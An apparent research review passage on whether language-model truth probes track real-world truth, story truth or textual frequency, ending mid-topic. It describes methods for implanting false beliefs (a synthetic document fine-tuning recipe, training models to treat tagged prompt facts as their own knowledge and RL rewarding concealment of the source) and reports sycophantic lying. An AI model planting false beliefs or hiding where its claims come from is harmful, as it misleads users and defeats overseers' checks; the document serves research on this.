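How much carries over from the real world is sometimes disputable. In one of the Sherlock Holmes stories, Holmes concludes that a Russell's viper climbed a rope to reach its victim. Futility Closet's *Truth in Fiction* (2014) explains that a real Russell's viper couldn't have done this. Lewis pointed out that the story never quite confirms Holmes's conclusion, so Holmes may have been wrong. But Lewis also offered a second version of his analysis, which replaces our world with the world as the story's original community believed it to be. If Conan Doyle's first readers believed that vipers climb ropes, Holmes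 may have been right. A researcher who labels "the viper climbed the rope" true or false has to choose between these versions. A model trained on what people have written might follow the version based on beliefs, and researchers could use popular errors of this kind to check.

Lewis (1983), in *Postscripts to "Truth in Fiction"*, added three complications that matter for labels.

- Facts carry over from other stories as well as from the real world. A dragon called Scrulch breathes fire even if his own tale barely mentions it, because readers combine it with what they know from other tales of dragons.
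- Fictions can contain other fictions. In one song, the singer plays a stockman called Ugly Dave, who boasts that he is the best at everything. In Dave's boast this is true, and in the song it is a lie. Marta's statement about the drawer has the same structure, since it is a false claim inside a novel.
- A fiction can contradict itself. Watson's wound is in his shoulder in one place and in his leg in another. Lewis would split such a fiction into consistent parts and count as true whatever holds in at least one of them. "Watson was wounded in the shoulder" is then true, and so is "Watson was wounded in the leg", but "Watson was wounded in both" is not, since he had only one wound.

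A model that kept one value for the wound's location would have to store either the shoulder or the leg. A model that stored references to the text could give either answer, depending on which passage the question led it to. Contradictory stories could therefore help distinguish the single-world hypothesis from answer-time assembly. But they are poor training examples for a probe, because their labels don't follow ordinary logic.

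### Probes across five kinds of truth

Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, tested whether a probe fitted to one kind of truth also works on others.

| Kind of truth | Example of a true item |
|---|---|
| Definitional | A triangle has three sides |
| Empirical | Water boils at 100°C at sea level |
| Logical | 99 < 100 |
| Fictional | Peter Pan can fly |
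| Ethical | A description of telling a jury the correct information, judged "not wrong" |

Ying and colleagues had a language model write about 1,200 statements of each kind except the ethical one, half true and half false. For the ethical set, they took 4,000 short descriptions of actions from an existing dataset. Some false statements negate a true one ("Peter Pan cannot fly"), while others substitute a wrong detail ("Captain America's real name is Tony Stark"). Every statement except the ethical ones appeared as the assistant's reply to "Please tell me a fact." For the main experiments, they averaged the residual stream at layer 33 of Llama 3.3 70B over the reply's tokens and fitted a logistic regression to the averages.

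The measure of success was AUROC, the probability that a probe scores a randomly chosen true item higher than a randomly chosen false one. Guessing gives 0.5, and getting every comparison backwards gives 0. Each probe scored above 0.95 on its own kind of truth and worked well on the other four. A probe trained only on facts about boiling water and capital cities can therefore identify "Peter Pan can fly" as the right claim about Peter Pan.

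The probes failed on two sets of lies. One set covered *sycophantic lying*. Ying and colleagues asked the model science and mathematics questions, then repeated each question with a biography of an expert user who states an answer. They counted the reply as a lie if the model switched to the user's answer, which happened in 8.5 per cent of cases. In the honest comparison cases, the user preferred the model's original answer, so both the lies and the honest replies agreed with the user.

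The other set began with the prompt "Pretend you're a dishonest person making statements about the world". Ying and colleagues labelled true statements under this prompt as lies, because they are not what the user asked for. Probes fitted to the five kinds of truth scored about 0.55 on both sets of lies. Probes fitted to the dishonest-person statements scored about 0.28 on the five kinds of truth.

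Because the labels are reversed for the dishonest-person statements, a probe that tracked literal truth under any prompt would score near 0 on them, and a probe that tracked whether the reply was what the user wanted would score near 1. The score of 0.55 means that the prompt nearly removed the separation between true and false along the probe's direction. The 0.28 comes from a probe that had learned to rank false statements above true ones. It still did so on ordinary statements, in about 72 per cent of pairs.

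Ying and colleagues fitted one probe to all the sets together, and it did about as well on each set as the best probe fitted to a single set. They conclude that a general direction exists, even though probes fitted to one domain miss it. But this direction can't mark literal truth, since the dishonest-person labels reverse it. It also can't mark only agreement with the user, because the honest and dishonest replies in the sycophancy set both agree with the user. It may be a sum of several narrower signals, as Ying and colleagues suggest.

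Their *truthfulness spectrum hypothesis* holds that general directions exist alongside directions that work for only one or a few kinds of truth. To find the narrower directions, they removed the general ones from the activations and fitted new probes to what was left. Most of the new probes worked on their own domain and did little better than chance elsewhere. When they erased the directions for a single kind of truth, probes fitted to another kind still worked on some domains and failed on others.

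Comparing the angles between probes can give a misleading picture here. The ordinary cosine similarity between two probe directions was close to zero for most pairs, including a pair in which a definitional probe scored 0.99 on empirical statements. The activations vary along fewer than 100 of the model's 8,192 dimensions, and the rest add noise to the angle. Ying and colleagues therefore weighted the similarity of directions a and b by the covariance Σ of the test activations:

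cos_Σ(a, b) = aᵀΣb / (√(aᵀΣa) · √(bᵀΣb))

This measure explained 98 per cent of the variance in how well probes transferred, compared with 56 per cent for the ordinary cosine. So a near-zero cosine between a probe for fiction and a probe for fact does not show that the model encodes the two separately.

Steering had small effects. Ying and colleagues added either a general or a domain-specific direction in Llama 3.1 8B while the model chose between a correct and an incorrect answer to each of 1,024 factual questions. On average, log P(correct) − log P(incorrect) changed by +0.05 with the domain-specific directions and −0.07 with the general one, which multiplies the odds by about 1.05 and 0.93. The edits changed the model's confidence but didn't reliably change its answers. All the questions were about the real world, so the experiment doesn't show whether steering along a direction for fictional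 truth would change answers about a story.

### What the shared direction might mark

Real-world truth alone cannot explain the transfer from fact to fiction. "Peter Pan cannot fly" is, if anything, true of our world, where nobody called Peter Pan can fly unaided, so a probe for real-world truth should score it above "Peter Pan can fly". Such a probe should also score "Steve Rogers" and "Tony Stark" equally as Captain America's real name, because Captain America does not exist.

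Two readings remain. The *story reading* is that the direction marks what is true in the world under discussion, and that the model supplies the silent operator when it recognises Peter Pan. The *frequency reading* is that the direction marks what texts commonly say, and many more texts say that Peter Pan can fly than that he can't. The fictional statements of Ying and colleagues can't distinguish these readings, because they all concern famous works and none follows a story. The frequency reading also fits Ravfogel and colleagues' account of how truth directions arise, in which a subject's true attribute is its frequent one.

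The dishonest-person prompt is some evidence against a pure frequency reading, in which the probe tracks only how often a statement occurs in the training data. The prompt doesn't change that frequency, so such a probe should have kept ranking the true statements first and scored near 0 instead of 0.55. But responding to an instruction to lie is different from representing the world of a story. When Lampinen and colleagues had Gemma write science-fiction stories, its scores for related facts barely moved. The questions were about the real world, though, so a model that kept story and fact separate would give the same result.

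### Famous fiction and invented names

The two readings lead to different predictions about fiction that no text has repeated. In *Epistemic Familiarity is Associated With Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, Dies, Maynard and colleagues (2025) compared statements from well-known fiction with statements using newly invented names in 21 open models. Examples are "The city of Bikini Bottom is located in the Pacific Ocean" for well-known fiction and "The city of Norminsk is located in Jamoates" for invented names. The statements were about cities, medical treatments and the meanings of words.

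Dies and colleagues treat all these statements as neither true nor false, including those that are correct in their story. Ying and colleagues would label the statement about Bikini Bottom true. Both labels are defensible, because Dies and colleagues evaluate the sentence without Lewis's operator, while Ying and colleagues evaluate it with the operator understood. A probe's accuracy on fiction can therefore be interpreted only if the researcher specifies whether the labels apply to sentences with or without the operator.

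In the first experiment, Dies and colleagues put 100 fictional or invented statements in the prompt, followed by a true statement such as "The city of Surat is located in India". The model had to say whether the last statement was true, false, or neither. The *retraction rate* is the percentage of statements the model had originally judged true that it no longer judged true. The table gives the median rate across models.

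| Statements placed in the prompt | Cities | Meanings of words |
|---|---|---|
| Invented names resembling real ones | 51 | 49 |
| Invented names resembling those in fiction | 53 | 67 |
| Well-known fiction | 27 | 34 |
| Well-known fiction, only claims correct in their story | 17 | 29 |

The difference was smaller for the medical statements. Dies and colleagues conclude that unfamiliar material makes a model's judgements of truth less stable. They had checked that the invented names matched real or fictional ones in letter-pair frequency, so unusual spelling is unlikely to explain the difference.

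Another possible explanation is that, after a hundred statements about places that don't exist, a model treats the whole list as describing an imaginary world and so answers "neither" for Surat. The retraction rate counts "false" and "neither" alike, so it doesn't distinguish between a model losing confidence in a fact and a model interpreting the question as being about an imaginary world. Reporting separate rates for the two answers would help, as would asking "Is this true in the real world?"

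In their second experiment, Dies and colleagues kept the prompt the same and changed the probe's labels. They fitted a linear probe with the fictional or invented statements counted as true, and checked whether it still recognised ordinary true statements. Retraction rates stayed below 2 per cent for cities, 4 per cent for medical treatments and 8 per cent for words. A linear probe can therefore class imaginary places with true statements and still recognise almost all the true ones, so where it places fiction depends heavily on the labels it receives. The experiment can't show that the model's representation of Surat survived a list of invented cities, because the model never processed Surat and the list together.

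### Unlikely, impossible and inconceivable events

A probe tested on fiction might also be tracking whether an event is possible at all. Lepori, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Is This Just Fantasy?*, studied how models distinguish four kinds of event. Chilling a drink with ice is probable, chilling it with snow is improbable, and chilling it with fire is impossible. Chilling it with yesterday is *inconceivable*, because yesterday isn't the kind of thing that can chill a drink in any world.

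For each pair of kinds, they took pairs of sentences, one of each kind, that differed in little else, and recorded the activations r₊ and r₋ at the final full stop. They averaged r₊ − r₋ over all the sentence pairs to get a vector v. To classify two new sentences, they checked whose activation had the larger dot product with v. They fitted the vectors on one dataset and tested them on three others, which contained different violations, such as "The laptop bought the teacher".

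In models with at least 2 billion parameters, the vectors matched or outperformed the probability the model assigned to the sentence, sometimes by a wide margin. Results in smaller models were mixed. Across model sizes, layers and stages of training, the distinction between inconceivable events and the rest appeared first. The distinction between improbable and impossible events appeared last, so a researcher who looks for it in a small model may find nothing.

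Lepori and colleagues also used the vectors to predict how many people would call an event possible. The table gives examples from Gemma 2 9B, in per cent.

| Someone is about to ... | People who call it possible | Predicted from the vectors | Predicted from sentence probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| clean a car | 100 | 99 | 70 |
| clean a cloud | 5 | 9 | 57 |
| stay awake for 5 days | 53 | 67 | 63 |
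| stay awake for 5 years | 5 | 25 | 60 |

The vectors distinguish the car from the cloud, but sentence probability hardly does. The sentences used to fit the vectors are about equally common in ordinary text across all four kinds, so the vectors can't simply reflect how common a sentence is. This makes it more plausible that models encode more than what is commonly written. However, the vectors can't replace a truth direction, because an event that could happen may not have happened.

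The causal evidence is preliminary, as Lepori and colleagues acknowledge. They added the vectors to the activations of two small models while the models completed 30 sentence openings. Without steering, Gemma 2 2B completed "Someone measured the furniture using a" with "tape measure" or "ruler". With the vector for impossible events, it produced "telescope" and "microscope". As expected, among the steered completions, the unsteered model assigned the highest probability to the improbable ones and the lowest to the inconceivable ones. But they compared steering only with no steering, and a random vector of the same size might also have produced less probable text.

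Plausibility complicates tests with fiction because its relation to truth varies with the story. In a realistic novel, most of what is true in the story could happen. In *Peter Pan*, it is true that a boy can fly, which is impossible in our world, and the ordinary claim that he can't is false. A probe for plausibility would identify true claims well in the novel and badly in *Peter Pan*, and averaging over a dataset with both could hide the difference. Lepori and colleagues used single sentences with no story around them, so it remains open whether their vectors would still mark flying as impossible a hundred pages into a book about fairies.

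### Crossing content with frame

To find out what a direction marks, the researcher has to vary a claim's content and its frame independently. Each claim should appear as a fact, as part of a story, and after a story that contradicts it. Some of the stories must be ones the model cannot have memorised. The table gives the score that each interpretation of the direction predicts for the claim in the first column.

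| Claim and what comes before it | True of our world | True in the story | What texts commonly say |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Paris is the capital of France", no story | High | High | High |
| "Paris is the capital of France", after a story that agrees | High | High | High |
| "Paris is the capital of France", after a story in which it is Lyon | High | Low | High |
| "Peter Pan can fly", no story | Low | High | High |
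| "Peter Pan can fly", after a new story in which he cannot | Low | Low | High |
| "The key is in the jar", after a new story in which it is | Low | High | No preference |

The first two rows can't separate any of the readings. The fourth, which represents the fictional statements of Ying and colleagues, rules out only real-world truth. The contradicting stories and the new story separate the remaining readings. "Low" means lower than the score for the opposite claim in the same context, since a probe's scores may all shift when the frame changes.

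Suppose, with invented numbers, that the average scores are 0.9 for claims true both in our world and in the story, 0.4 for claims true only in our world, 0.7 for claims true only in the story, and 0.2 for claims true in neither. Being true in the story adds

(0.9 + 0.7)/2 − (0.4 + 0.2)/2 = 0.5

and being true in our world adds

(0.9 + 0.4)/2 − (0.7 + 0.2)/2 = 0.2.

A test with only the first and last groups would show a difference of 0.7, the sum of the two effects, but not how much each contributed.

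For the new stories, the researcher should assign the facts at random, so that the key is in the jar in half the copies and in the drawer in the other half. Without the story, the model should then do no better than chance on questions about the key. Ordinary names and objects are safer than invented words, since the results of Dies and colleagues suggest that a text full of unfamiliar names also affects a model's other judgements. A probe could still succeed by detecting that a claim repeats words from the story. To prevent this, a character should state the wrong location as plainly as the narrator states the right one, as Marta does.

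Some stories should also give their world unusual rules. After a small study of contradictions and paradoxes in Gemma 3 4B, Lee (2026), in *When Language Describes the Impossible*, recommends artificial worlds whose rules are stated in the prompt. A probe in that study separated coherent from incoherent statements with a balanced accuracy of 0.79, but every coherent statement was a control, so the probe may partly have detected which statements were controls. If keys float in a story, "the key floated to the ceiling" can be true in the story though impossible in reality, and the researcher can pair it with an ordinary claim that is false in the story. Facts that the story leaves the reader to infer, such as the constable's heart or Scrulch's fire, belong in a separate group, because their labels depend on a theory of what carries over into a story.

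Testing an edit to the model's activations requires questions that state the operator explicitly, such as "in the novel". Suppose the model reads a novel in which the capital of France is Lyon, and the researcher replaces the activations at the sentence that says so with those from a copy in which the capital is Marseille.

| "In the novel, what is the capital?" | "What is the capital in reality?" | Probable effect of the edit |
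|---|---|---|
| Lyon | Paris | None |
| Marseille | Paris | It changed the value for the story alone |
| Marseille | Marseille | It changed a value that both answers use |
| Paris | Paris | It damaged the story's value, and the model fell back on what it had learned in training |

Before the edit, the model must answer "Lyon" to the question about the novel and "Paris" to the question about reality. The researcher should also ask "What is the capital of France?" without mentioning the novel or reality, to find out which world the model assumes by default, but shouldn't count either answer as a failure.

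A matching test holds the content fixed and changes the frame. The same passage about the key can open with "From a novel" or "From a police report". If the researcher copies activations thought to carry only the frame from the report into the novel, the model should still give the same location for the key, but its answer to "Did this really happen?" should change from no to yes. If the location changes too, the copied activations carry more than the frame.

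## Testing with false claims, in the prompt and in training

A police report, unlike a novel, is supposed to be true, but it can still be wrong. Marta might mistakenly tell the constable that the key was in the drawer, and he might write that down as fact. If the report is in a model's prompt, the activations can carry the false claim for as long as the report stays in the context. If the model was trained on the report, any trace of the claim is in the weights and can affect conversations that don't mention the report. A truth probe might give the claim a high score in both cases, but correcting it in the prompt may not correct it in the weights, or vice versa.

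### Premises that move a truth score

*Truth-value judgment in language models* (Schouten, Bloem and colleagues, 2024) measured how the sentences before a claim affect its truth score. One test item asks whether New York has its shortest day in December or June. It then gives premises, such as that New York is in the northern hemisphere, labels each one "correct" or "incorrect", and proposes an answer. The researchers could reverse the labels on the premises, replace the premises with unrelated ones or random characters, or leave them out.

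A logistic regression fitted to Llama 2 7B on items without premises gave the proposed answers an average probability of 0.50. The direction it found still responded to context when premises were added. The average rose to 0.78 with premises that supported an answer and fell to 0.24 with premises that contradicted it.

The probe also responds to irrelevant context. On average, random characters in place of the premises changed an answer's score 1.04 times as much as the real premises did, and unrelated premises changed it 0.90 times as much. These ratios ignore whether a score went up or down, so the changes may partly cancel out over many items. For a single item, though, a shift of the expected size is weak evidence that the model has used the premise. When Schouten and colleagues fitted the probe on items that included premises, the ratios fell to 0.52 and 0.58, which are still large.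 A causal test therefore needs a control text in which an irrelevant sentence replaces the relevant one.

The reversed labels test whether the score follows the text or the model's own knowledge. If it follows the text, support for an answer should fall when the text calls the supporting premise incorrect. The label should have no effect if the score follows the model's knowledge, because New York is in the northern hemisphere whatever the text claims. In the later layers of OLMo 7B, the instruction-tuned version was more sensitive to the label than the base version. Schouten and colleagues suggest that instruction tuning makes a model more likely to represent earlier assertions as true, even against its own evaluation, but they compared only this one pair of models.

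They also moved the activations of affirmed premises towards "false" along a truth direction in layers 8 to 14 of Llama 2 13B. Answers supported by the premises then scored up to about ten percentage points lower, and answers contradicted by the premises scored higher. This suggests that a premise's position along the direction partly determines where later claims fall. But the researchers measured the effect with the same direction they had used for the edit, so the result doesn't show that the model's answers changed.

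Adarsh, Maistro and Lioma (2026), in *How Context Shapes Truth*, asked whether context also changes the direction itself. For each statement, they took the difference between the activations just before the model writes a true completion and those just before it writes a false one. They did this with context (v_c) and without it (v_nc), and computed the angle between the two vectors:

θ = arccos( v_c · v_nc / (‖v_c‖ ‖v_nc‖) )

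In four models with 3 to 12 billion parameters, the vectors were nearly at right angles in the early layers. The angle between them shrank in the middle layers, then stayed level or grew again in the later layers. Much of this happens with any added text, so the table shows how many degrees further relevant context turns the vector than unrelated context does. It gives the range over five kinds of unrelated context, in the last layer.

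| Model | Context that contradicts what the model should know | Context that agrees with it |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 13.0 to 22.4 | −10.3 to 2.5 |
| Mistral Nemo 12B | 12.5 to 16.7 | 0.1 to 4.9 |
| Qwen3 4B | −0.8 to 8.5 | −9.1 to −1.5 |
| SmolLM3 3B | 2.0 to 4.9 | −3.1 to 1.7 |

Contradicting context rotated the vector more than agreeing context did in all four models, and much more in the two larger ones. With context, the vector's squared length was between 0.85 and 1.34 times its value without context, depending on the model and dataset. The contradicting texts come from a dataset built for models larger than these four, so some of them may contradict information these models never learned.

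The rotation is harder to interpret. The prompt told the model whether to support or refute the statement, so the vector may partly encode that instruction. Adarsh and colleagues also used ordinary angles, which Ying and colleagues found to be poor predictors of whether a probe transfers. Neither the angle nor the length consistently predicted changes in the output probabilities. The rotation is a good reason to recheck a probe whenever the context contradicts common knowledge, but it does not show that the model's beliefs have changed, since a model that represented only the claims in the text could produce the same shift.

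### Training on documents from a false world

Researchers now often use *synthetic document fine-tuning* (SDF) to train a falsehood into a model's weights. *Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder and colleagues, 2025) used the following recipe, based on work by Wang and colleagues.

1. Write a description, several paragraphs long, of a world in which the claim is true, including background and consequences.
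2. Have a language model write many kinds of documents set in that world, such as news articles, textbooks and academic papers, and then revise them.
3. Put a short marker before each document, and add an equal number of ordinary web pages. Without these two measures, the trained model brings up the claim in answers to unrelated questions.
4. Train the model further to predict the text of all the documents, but not the marker.

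The training data for each claim consisted of 40,000 synthetic documents and 40,000 web pages, and most of the experiments used Llama 3.3 70B. One claim was that cakes bake at 450°F, when the usual temperature is 350°F. The variety of the documents seems to matter. In *FictionalQA*, Kirchenbauer, Mongkolsupawan and colleagues (2025) trained models on texts about invented events and found that plain lists of facts improved the models' answers least.

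Slocum and colleagues define *belief depth* as how much an implanted claim behaves like knowledge from the model's original training. They measured it through generalization, robustness and internal representation, and compared SDF with two other methods. One was a system prompt (instructions at the start of the conversation), the most effective of 20 written to be as convincing as possible. The other was AlphaEdit, which directly changes selected weights to replace one stored fact with another.

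Generalization means the model uses the claim where it is only indirectly relevant. The researchers asked for code for a smart oven, safety rules for a commercial bakery, and a rough estimate of a bakery's maintenance budget, which depends on how hot the ovens run. Models given the prompt or trained with SDF usually answered in line with the false claim, while models edited with AlphaEdit did poorly.

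Robustness means that the model keeps to the claim under scrutiny. In one test, the researchers told the model that its training had included something false and asked it to answer from first principles. In another, a second model argued against the claim over four turns. The prompted models often gave up the claim, but most of the SDF models kept to it. Longer reasoning made little difference to an SDF-trained Qwen3 32B. The SDF models that gave up the claim had been trained on claims that contradict basic knowledge. One, trained to believe that gravity follows an inverse cube law, used the law to solve physics problems but called it false when asked to find the errors in a text.

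To test how the model represented the implanted claims internally, Slocum and colleagues fitted a truth probe on 200 ordinary questions and counted how often it scored the implanted claim as true and the real fact as false. Both SDF and prompting produced this reversal for most claims, except the most absurd. With prompting, the probe scored the falsehood as true even though the model would abandon it when challenged. This fits the results on premises. An ordinary truth probe can respond to what the current text asserts, so its score doesn't show whether the claim has replaced anything the model knew.

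A stricter test searched for any linear difference between implanted falsehoods and truths. The researchers implanted 20 false and 20 true claims in Llama 3.1 8B and added 20 facts without implanting them. They trained a probe to separate true from false on 59 of the 60 topics and tested it on the remaining one, repeating this for each topic. The probe identified most of the false claims, but under SDF it missed those about events after the model's original training data ended and three of the five about earlier events. A probe may pick out a false claim even if the model believes it. One such probe relied partly on features for hypothetical situations and for how normal a text is, and the synthetic documents contain more words expressing surprise than ordinary web pages do.

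How the training text frames a falsehood can also affect what a model represents as true, even when the model gives the same false answer. In *Knowingly Wrong*, Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues (2026) took 12 recent events whose true outcome the model Qwen3.6-27B strongly preferred, and created two sets of training answers with the same false outcome for each. They generated the first set with an instruction to assert the outcome and never admit that it was false, and the second with a description of a world in which it had happened and what had followed. They removed the instruction and the description before training. Both sets taught the model to state the falsehood, but a truth probe usually still favoured the real outcome after training on the first set and the false one after training on the second. The first set also caused more misbehaviour on unrelated questions for 11 of the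 12 events.

### A false fact inside a tag

SDF needs a new training run for every set of claims. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, tried to train a single model that treats any fact in a special tag as its own knowledge. They trained it on documents about many false facts, putting the relevant fact in the tag before each document and computing the loss only on the document. At test time, the system prompt contains a tagged fact that the model was not trained on.

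Training on documents alone made the model assert false facts even when no tag was present. Sutradhar and Roger therefore added ordinary questions, paired with the original model's answers, that had no tag, an empty tag, or a tag with an irrelevant fact. They also included documents with true facts so that the model wouldn't learn to treat the tag itself as a sign of falsehood.

The main measure, the *belief rate*, is the share of responses that act on the fact without mentioning the tag or the prompt in either the answer or the reasoning before it. In one example, the tag contains the false claim that Bill Gates founded Apple in 1995, and the user asks how old the company is. The model writes that it remembers the founding in 1995, uses 2023 as the current year, and answers 28.

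On simple questions about unseen facts, the original Qwen3-8B had a belief rate of 0.09. When it went along with a tagged fact, it almost always said where the fact came from. Training on 100 facts raised the belief rate to 0.65, and training on 10,000 raised it to 0.86. Most of the rise came with the first 100 facts, and each further tenfold increase added about 0.1. The model seems to have learned fairly quickly to treat the contents of the tag as fact, and then to have done so more reliably.

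Each fact came with 100 documents, so the models with more facts also trained on more text. The extra text probably isn't the main cause of the rise, because in a separate experiment with 40 facts, increasing the number of documents per fact from 100 to 500 raised the rate only from 0.28 to 0.32. A more serious limitation is that the same language model wrote the training facts and the unseen ones. The rate also rose on false claims from two public datasets, from about 0.16 with 100 training facts to about 0.6 with 4,000.

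Other results suggest that part of the measured belief is only compliance with the prompt. After training on 1,000 or more facts, Qwen3.6-27B acted on the tagged fact about 90 per cent of the time, but it acted on the fact without citing the prompt at most 20 per cent of the time. Even responses that pass the measure can be ambiguous. In one published example, the model is asked how many years separate Facebook's founding from the creation of Python "based on this account", and its reasoning refers to "the given account". A judge still counted the response as belief that didn't cite the source.

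Sutradhar and Roger also trained the model with reinforcement learning, rewarding it when it acted on a tagged fact without ever naming the tag or prompt as its source. The belief rate rose, matching that of single-fact SDF on some tests. But they warn that training against one of their measures of belief makes those measures harder to trust, because the model may simply have learned not to mention the tag. In one failed run, for example, the model almost stopped reasoning before its answers, and its belief rate reached 1.0.

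### What the Jacobian lens reads

Because of this danger, Sutradhar and Roger also examined the activations with the *Jacobian lens*, which Gurnee and colleagues introduced in 2026. It estimates which words an intermediate vector pushes the model towards, including words the model never writes. Let hₗ be the residual stream at layer l. The lens computes a score for every token in the vocabulary:

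scores = U · norm(Jₗ hₗ)

Here norm is the model's final normalization step, and U is the matrix that turns the last layer's vector into token scores. The matrix Jₗ approximates the Jacobian, which measures how much each component of the last layer's vector changes when a component of hₗ changes slightly. An older method, the logit lens, leaves out Jₗ and so treats a middle-layer vector as if it were already in the last layer's form.

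Sutradhar and Roger took the ten highest-scoring tokens at each position and counted how many were on a list of English and Chinese words such as "false", "wrong" and "mistaken". The table gives the average count in layers 16 to 28 at the end of the tag, before the model has written anything.

| Model and tagged fact | Average count of falsity words |
|---|---|
| Original model, true fact | 0.007 |
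| Original model, false fact | 0.534 |
| Single-fact SDF model, its own false fact | 0.006 |
| Single-fact SDF model, another false fact | 0.324 |
| Model trained with the tag, true fact | 0.010 |
| Model trained with the tag, unseen false fact | 0.013 |

So the original model represents a false claim in its prompt as false. After training with the tag, the lens reading is about the same for a false fact as for a true one. A mismatch between the original model's lens and the trained model cannot be the whole explanation, because lenses fitted separately to each trained model gave much the same result.

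Two further results make the low reading less conclusive. Training also lowered the count for false statements in the system prompt outside the tag, from 1.74 to between 0.31 and 0.34, so the trained models produce fewer signs of falsity in general, as well as hardly any inside the tag. Sutradhar and Roger also checked whether the reading predicted which facts a model would defend when a user challenged it twice. In the model trained with the tag but without reinforcement learning, the two were essentially uncorrelated across facts (+0.03). After reinforcement learning the correlation was −0.37, meaning the model more often gave up facts with a higher falsity reading.

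The lens also can't show whether a model believes a sentence or only accepts it for the sake of a text. A model reading an untrue sentence in a novel might produce no words for "false" because nothing in the novel calls for them. It would help to test the same sentence twice, once with the tag and once introduced as a line from a novel. If the count of words for "false" were low both times, it would not show that the tag had changed the model's view of the real world.

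### Invented things that start to seem real

Training on false documents can also affect beliefs that have nothing to do with the documents. Nutter, Roytburg and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-training Interventions, Ex Post Facto*, call one such effect *reality drift*, in which a model begins to treat unrelated invented things as real. To measure it, they ask whether an entity e is real or fictional and compare the probabilities of the two words:

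p(e) = P(real) / (P(real) + P(fictional))

*Reality separation* is the average of p(e) over real entities minus its average over fictional ones. Sutradhar and Roger used 24 pairs, each matching a real entity with a fictional one of the same type, such as the mineral olivine and the invented mineral "orrenite".

| Model | p(e) for real entities | p(e) for invented entities | Separation |
|---|---|---|---|
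| Original | 0.946 | 0.008 | 0.938 |
| Single-fact SDF, average of 25 models | 0.963 | 0.343 | 0.620 |
| Trained with the tag | 0.958 | 0.116 | 0.842 |

The loss comes entirely from greater confidence that invented things are real, since confidence in the real ones hardly changed. The loss was much smaller for famous fiction, such as Hogwarts, where separation fell from 0.992 to 0.925 after single-fact training and to 0.985 after training with the tag. The system prompts in this test were empty or generic and contained no tag, so the result shows what training changed in the weights, but not how well the model separates real from invented things when the tag contains a false fact.

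Nutter and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B on documents meant to give it particular behaviours, and the drift was larger. The model's probability that the Tyrell Corporation, a company in the film *Blade Runner*, is real rose from 3 to 53 per cent. Putting a marker before each document, like the one in Slocum and colleagues' recipe, removed much of the drift but also weakened the intended behaviour. The researchers also tried *grafting*, which means training the base model on the documents and adding the resulting change in weights to the post-trained model. This limited the rise for the Tyrell Corporation to 18 per cent.

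With their truth probes, by contrast, the gap between real and made-up entities narrowed mainly because the average score for real ones fell from 76 to 60 per cent, while the average for made-up ones rose only from 45 to 50. Researchers should therefore report both averages as well as the difference, and shouldn't assume that a probe and a question measure the same thing.

### Whose belief did the edit change?

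An edited model may state the new fact when asked directly but fail to apply it elsewhere. *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing* (Hase, Hofweber and colleagues, 2024) explains why this failure is hard to interpret. If a model simulates the people who wrote its training text, as Andreas argues, an edit might change the views of only some of the agents it can simulate. A typical edit makes the model complete "The Space Needle is in" with "London". The edit specifies no speaker, source or conversation, so it doesn't determine whose belief should change.

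Hase and colleagues give three possible explanations for an edit that fails to spread:

- The editing method is inadequate.
- The model cannot keep its beliefs consistent.
- The model is trying to reproduce its training data, including the views of different authors, and not to hold consistent beliefs.

Sometimes the correct consequences are also unclear. If a model learns that Obama and Trudeau are compatriots, both might be American, both Canadian, or both from somewhere else. To get exact answers, Hase and colleagues trained a network from scratch on a generated corpus in which, for example, a person's place of education makes certain occupations more likely. After an edit, they compared the network's probabilities with those of an ideal Bayesian reasoner. The edits spread poorly to related facts. Switching between authors probably didn't cause this, because the corpus has no authors with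 rival views, but the network may still have been reproducing sentences without keeping its facts consistent.

The newer measures mostly reflect the method used to give the model a false claim. Slocum and colleagues gave one model the same false claims in several ways, and the claims spread far better with SDF than with AlphaEdit. Poor methods therefore caused many failures. But SDF's synthetic documents may state the consequences being tested, so the model could repeat a consequence without deriving it from the claim. The tagged facts avoid this problem because the model had no training documents about them and had to work out their consequences from the fact in the prompt.

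To test the model's own consistency, a researcher needs to know how reliably the model draws the same kind of conclusion from facts it learned before the edit. If the model cannot estimate a bakery's maintenance costs from the usual oven temperature, a wrong estimate after the edit is only weak evidence about the edit.

The least settled of the three questions is whether an edit changed only some of the agents a model can simulate. The robustness tests change the frame, for instance by telling the model to distrust its recent training, and claims that survive are probably not tied to one phrasing. But in nearly all these tests the model answers as the assistant. To test this question, researchers would have to ask the edited model the same questions in roles whose views the edit should affect and in roles whose views it should not. In the persona results for Llama and Qwen, stated claims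 changed much more than truth scores did, which is a reason not to rely on what the model says in a role.

### Naming the target of an edit

Before editing, a researcher should state whether the edit is meant to change the world of the text, one speaker's view, or the model's general knowledge. The test should then check a consequence of each, and all three should start with different values.

A novel might be set in a town where cakes bake at 450°F, though Ida, an apprentice, believes they bake at 400°F. For real kitchens, the model usually answers 350°F. The researcher changes one of these three values to 500°F and asks the model about paper cake cases that scorch at 475°F.

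| Value changed to 500°F | Will the cases scorch in the novel? | Does Ida expect them to scorch? | Would they scorch in a real kitchen? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | No | No | No |
| The novel's temperature | Yes | No | No |
| Ida's belief | No | Yes | No |
| The model's general knowledge | No | No | Yes |
| A value that all three answers use | Yes | Yes | Yes |

None of these questions mentions an oven temperature, so the model can't answer by repeating the edited value. Half the questions should ask whether the cases will survive, so that a general tendency to answer "yes" isn't mistaken for success. A change to general knowledge should also carry over to a second novel that never mentions the temperature, because readers fill in such details from the real world.

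An edit to the activations lasts only while the model keeps using them, so the researcher has to ask about real kitchens in the same conversation. After an edit to the weights, the questions should also appear in a new conversation without the novel, in more than one role, and alongside questions about unrelated invented things. The training documents should not include the consequence being tested. If the training rewards any measure of belief, the researcher needs a different measure to judge the result.

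If the model now gives 500°F for real kitchens but still says that the cases won't scorch there, the next step is to test whether it can make the same inference from a fact it already knew. If it can't, the failure may lie in its reasoning about scorching. If it can, the edit has probably changed the answer to one question without changing the knowledge that other answers use. If the model applies the new temperature as the assistant but not when playing a cookery teacher, the edit may have changed only one of the speakers it can simulate.

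## Testing for details the text never states

In the boathouse passage Marta puts on a coat, but the passage doesn't give its colour. Such text is *underspecified*, meaning that more than one situation fits it. A model could represent no colour at all, a probability for each colour (perhaps 0.5 for black and 0.3 for grey), or one definite colour, as if the passage had stated it.

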